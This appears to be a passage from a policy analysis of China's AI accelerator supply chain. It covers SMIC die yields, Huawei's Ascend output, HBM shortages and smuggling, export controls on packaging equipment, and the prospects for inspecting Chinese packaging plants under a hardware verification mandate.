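Huawei can design an accelerator, have SMIC make the dies and have SJ Semiconductor package them, all inside China, so a foreign government can't impose a packaging mandate on any of the companies involved. It can only try to limit the number of accelerators made this way by restricting what these companies still need from abroad. Whether this works depends on which of those inputs runs out first.

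Logic dies no longer seem to be the scarcest component. According to CSIS, SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers in early 2025, and only 16 of the 80 Ascend 910B dies on a wafer (20 percent) were fully functional. The *Financial Times* had reported a yield of 40 percent, which CSIS's sources rejected. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked with reduced performance. SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that its capacity for 7 nanometers and below would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

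Huawei has also made its dies smaller. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950, the main accelerator of 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters where the 910C had two of about 665, and thinks yield is the likely reason. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of good dies Y shrinks exponentially with die area A:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimeter. A yield of 20 percent on a die of 6.66 square centimeters implies a D of about 0.24. With the same D, a die of 4 square centimeters has a yield of 38 percent. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and 54 of them would work. That is enough for 27 accelerators, compared with eight from a wafer of the older dies.

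Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If each wafer yields 27 and 80 percent survive packaging, Huawei would need about 4,000 wafers a month, or 7 percent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast. SMIC makes the 950's dies on a newer process, which may have more defects, but even with twice as many defects, Huawei would need only about 11,000 wafers a month. SMIC also has to make phone chips and supply other designers, but it would still have a lot of spare capacity.

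Smaller dies make packaging more important to China. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes without better lithography. A government that wanted to hold back Chinese accelerators might therefore see strong reasons to restrict packaging, and China would have equally strong reasons to protect it.

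### Memory in late 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that HBM would run short. By then China had obtained about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took full effect. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, and concluded that Huawei couldn't make a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM.

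By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei will make 1.5 million. The table shows where the memory for them comes from.

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

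The prediction about HBM has held up fairly well, since only half of these accelerators have any. Huawei passed a million accelerators by designing a chip that doesn't use HBM. Another third of the total used foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile that supplied most of it to run out in 2026.

The figure of 240,000 units with Chinese HBM may be too high. Those units would need 960,000 stacks, at four each, but ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported in April 2026 that CXMT was ordering only enough material to make HBM3 samples, and quoted an industry official who doubted that mass production would begin that year. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* judged in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. According to the same article, Huawei puts its own brand of HBM in its accelerators and doesn't say who makes it,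 so outsiders who can't identify the factory can't count the stacks it ships.

CXMT has moved on to a newer generation, HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, cites people who said that limited production would begin within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of the output was usable. SK Hynix, the market leader, gets about 70 percent. One source said the memory performed more like HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says that Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon were testing it and might use it in products in 2027.

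Prices also point to a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon and two smaller designers had also raised prices. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM.

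#### Memory hidden in other chips

Some smuggled HBM enters China attached to chips whose only purpose is to carry it. Patel and colleagues reported that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with chips that didn't work but had HBM in the package. They thought this had stopped once they exposed it. Stan's article, published more than a year later, describes smuggling using decoy processors and through Hong Kong. Epoch AI estimates how much HBM gets in from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, and calls its estimate highly speculative.

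A packaging mandate could help if smugglers have HBM attached to decoy chips outside China. If the mandate covered every package that contains HBM, whatever the logic die is for, an enrolled packager would have to install and test a verification feature on a chip that computes nothing. That would be hard to do without noticing that the chip is a decoy. A mandate on packagers outside China could therefore reduce the supply of smuggled HBM, and with it the number of accelerators that unenrolled Chinese packagers can make. This is an inference from the smuggling reports, and smugglers could switch to loose HBM stacks.

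#### How long the shortage might last

CXMT has the money to expand. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that the company raised 66.6 billion yuan in its July share listing and made a profit of 54.4 billion in the third quarter. The article cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that CXMT's total memory capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. Epoch AI's model projects that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later.

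Better yields would add to this without a new factory. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, the same wafers would give it 2.8 times as much usable memory. Satellite pictures and equipment orders wouldn't show the change. Forecasts of CXMT's progress have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In October 2025, 聯合新聞網 relayed a Chinese report that CXMT would mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. HBM3 was late, but HBM3E went into early production before the end of 2026.

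Huawei is also working on a different way of building HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a design that the company will present at a chip conference in 2027. Huawei bonds together five whole wafers plus a control chip. Other makers connect the layers with metal-filled holes through the silicon. US controls cover the machines that fill those holes, but Epoch AI lists the machines that bond wafers as uncontrolled. Huawei may have chosen the design partly for that reason. But a company bonding whole wafers can't pick out the good dies first. If 80 percent of the dies on each of five wafers work, only 33 percent of the stacks will have five good layers, before counting any bonding faults. The only public information about the design so far comes from the conference program.

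#### What a small output means for coverage

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. If these were the only two suppliers and every Nvidia accelerator had the feature, coverage by computing power would be about 96 percent. Counting Google, AMD and Amazon would raise that figure. Huawei's share is much larger by number of accelerators, since its 1.5 million are almost a tenth of the 15.8 million that DIGITIMES expects worldwide.

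According to Epoch AI, by 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM alone, and Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. Coverage would then rise to about 99 percent, entirely because of Nvidia's growth. The unverified computing power made each year would stay about the same, enough for ten data centers of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, although Huawei sells to many customers and no single developer would get all of it.

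A shortage that leaves Huawei with 1 percent of Nvidia's output may reassure people who worry about commercial competition, which is Epoch AI's subject, but it may offer no protection against a secret training run.

### Controls on packaging machines

Foreign governments could try to limit Chinese packaging by blocking sales of packaging machines to China. Current controls only partly do this. Epoch AI's list covers the machines for hybrid bonding, but a production line for interposer packages needs many of the same machines.

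| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Gluing thin wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group, 3M | No |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
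| Placing dies by hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The November 2026 rule doesn't appear to change this, since the Bureau's summary of it mentions no packaging machines.

Washington could add the missing steps to the list, but most of the important suppliers are Japanese or European. Patel and colleagues write that the United States routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch firms from its equipment controls because those countries have their own, but these often come six months later or never. Chinese buyers use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Patel and colleagues add that neither country's rules stop a machine from being resold through a third country. In 2025, CXMT could still buy leading equipment for vertical connections from Japanese suppliers.

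Inspection machines might be the best candidate for a new control. KLA and Onto are American and Camtek is Israeli, so only two governments would have to agree. CSIS reports that a lack of inspection and measuring tools helped keep SMIC's yield low. Such a lack may also lower the yield of large packages, where a single fault can ruin two logic dies and all the memory. But a control on inspection machines would make Chinese accelerators more expensive without stopping their production.

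Chinese companies have also shown that they can pass machines to one another. CSIS's sources said that two Chinese chip firms, SiEn and Pensun, bought American equipment that they said was for older chips, and denied any connection with Huawei. They never used some of the equipment. They negotiated a sale to SMIC in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. By then, the machines and others from a Huawei plant were either installed in SMIC's advanced factory or on site ready to install. Similarly, a packager that isn't on the US Entity List could order machines and pass them to SJ Semiconductor, which is on the list.

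Some stockpiling may already be under way. Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, though Epoch treats this as a noisy signal. Chinese toolmakers are also working on replacements, and one of them, Naura, unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

A packager uses up its materials, so an interposer line with no resin or solder stops within months, while a bonding machine runs for years. SJ Semiconductor reported a shortage of core materials, which suggests some leverage, but controlling such ordinary materials would affect all of Chinese chip packaging and probably bring retaliation.

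Tighter controls now would slow the growth of Chinese packaging but would not affect the lines already running in Jiangyin. They might also make China less willing to let inspectors see those lines.

### Declaring and inspecting Chinese plants

Only the Chinese government could require the feature in accelerators made entirely in China. It would have to join the mandate, declare the plants that can do the work, and let inspectors into them.

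The reason to try this soon is that so few plants are involved. SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, does most of the mainland's 2.5D packaging. According to CSIS, a single SMIC factory in Shanghai made all of China's 7-nanometer dies in early 2025. A first declaration might list one foundry, one or two packagers and two memory makers. Inspectors could check the declaration against shipments among those companies.

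Inspectors would need the companies' own test records to count the good dies, because outside estimates of SMIC's yield differed by a factor of two. If 10,000 wafers produce 160,000 good dies at the lower estimate and 320,000 at the higher one, the difference is enough for 80,000 accelerators with two dies each. Inspectors who relied on published estimates could not tell whether those accelerators existed.

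But the list will be longer by 2028, as SJ Semiconductor and JCET build new plants. 聯合新聞網 reported that CXMT would also open a plant in Shanghai in late 2026 to stack HBM. The plant's staff will have many of the skills needed to package accelerators.

Huawei is the harder problem. Patel and colleagues write that it wants to own the production of its logic, memory and packaging. They describe a growing network of related companies, some of them fronts, that has built large new chip factories and spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024. A packaging hall is smaller than a chip factory and easier to mistake for something else. If Huawei opened one under another company's name, a declaration that listed SJ Semiconductor would look complete even if it omitted that hall.

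State backing makes this worse. A packager with public money can run a line at a loss, so inspectors couldn't assume that a plant with poor yields will close. The government would also be sponsoring the companies described in the declaration it signs. According to CSIS, Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies toward over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the entire chip supply chain by 2028.

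Still, five or ten plants are not too many to inspect. It gets harder to be sure that there are no hidden ones. Tracking dies and memory helps more with this than looking for buildings, because every packager of AI accelerators needs a supply of both. If inspectors also count good dies at SMIC and memory stacks at CXMT, a hidden packager can get them only if someone falsifies the supply figures. If China is inside an agreement, a mandate that covered its packagers but not its foundries and memory makers would lose the best check on the packagers. Starting early would also help, because inspectors who had measured normal yields at Jiangyin for two years would be better able to judge the figures from a new plant in Shanghai.

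#### What China might want

China's government does not seem to have taken a public position on inspecting packaging plants, but it has reacted badly to the idea of American verification features. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market, citing American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors. The complaint suggests that China would refuse a sealed American feature, but it doesn't rule out China accepting one that Chinese engineers could examine or design themselves, because it concerned a foreign company's chips under foreign law.

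The obvious offer in return is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since Chinese negotiators have already asked for looser controls on it. Foreign makers could sell HBM to Chinese packagers that accept inspectors and install the feature. The makers' delivery records would then give inspectors an independent count of the HBM supplied, which they could compare with the packagers' output.

The drawback for the United States would be a much stronger Chinese industry. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei might make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had all the HBM it could use, and expected about 300,000 otherwise. American officials who see the memory shortage as their main advantage would probably not give it up for the right to inspect. They might reconsider as CXMT's yields improve, but by then China would need the memory less.
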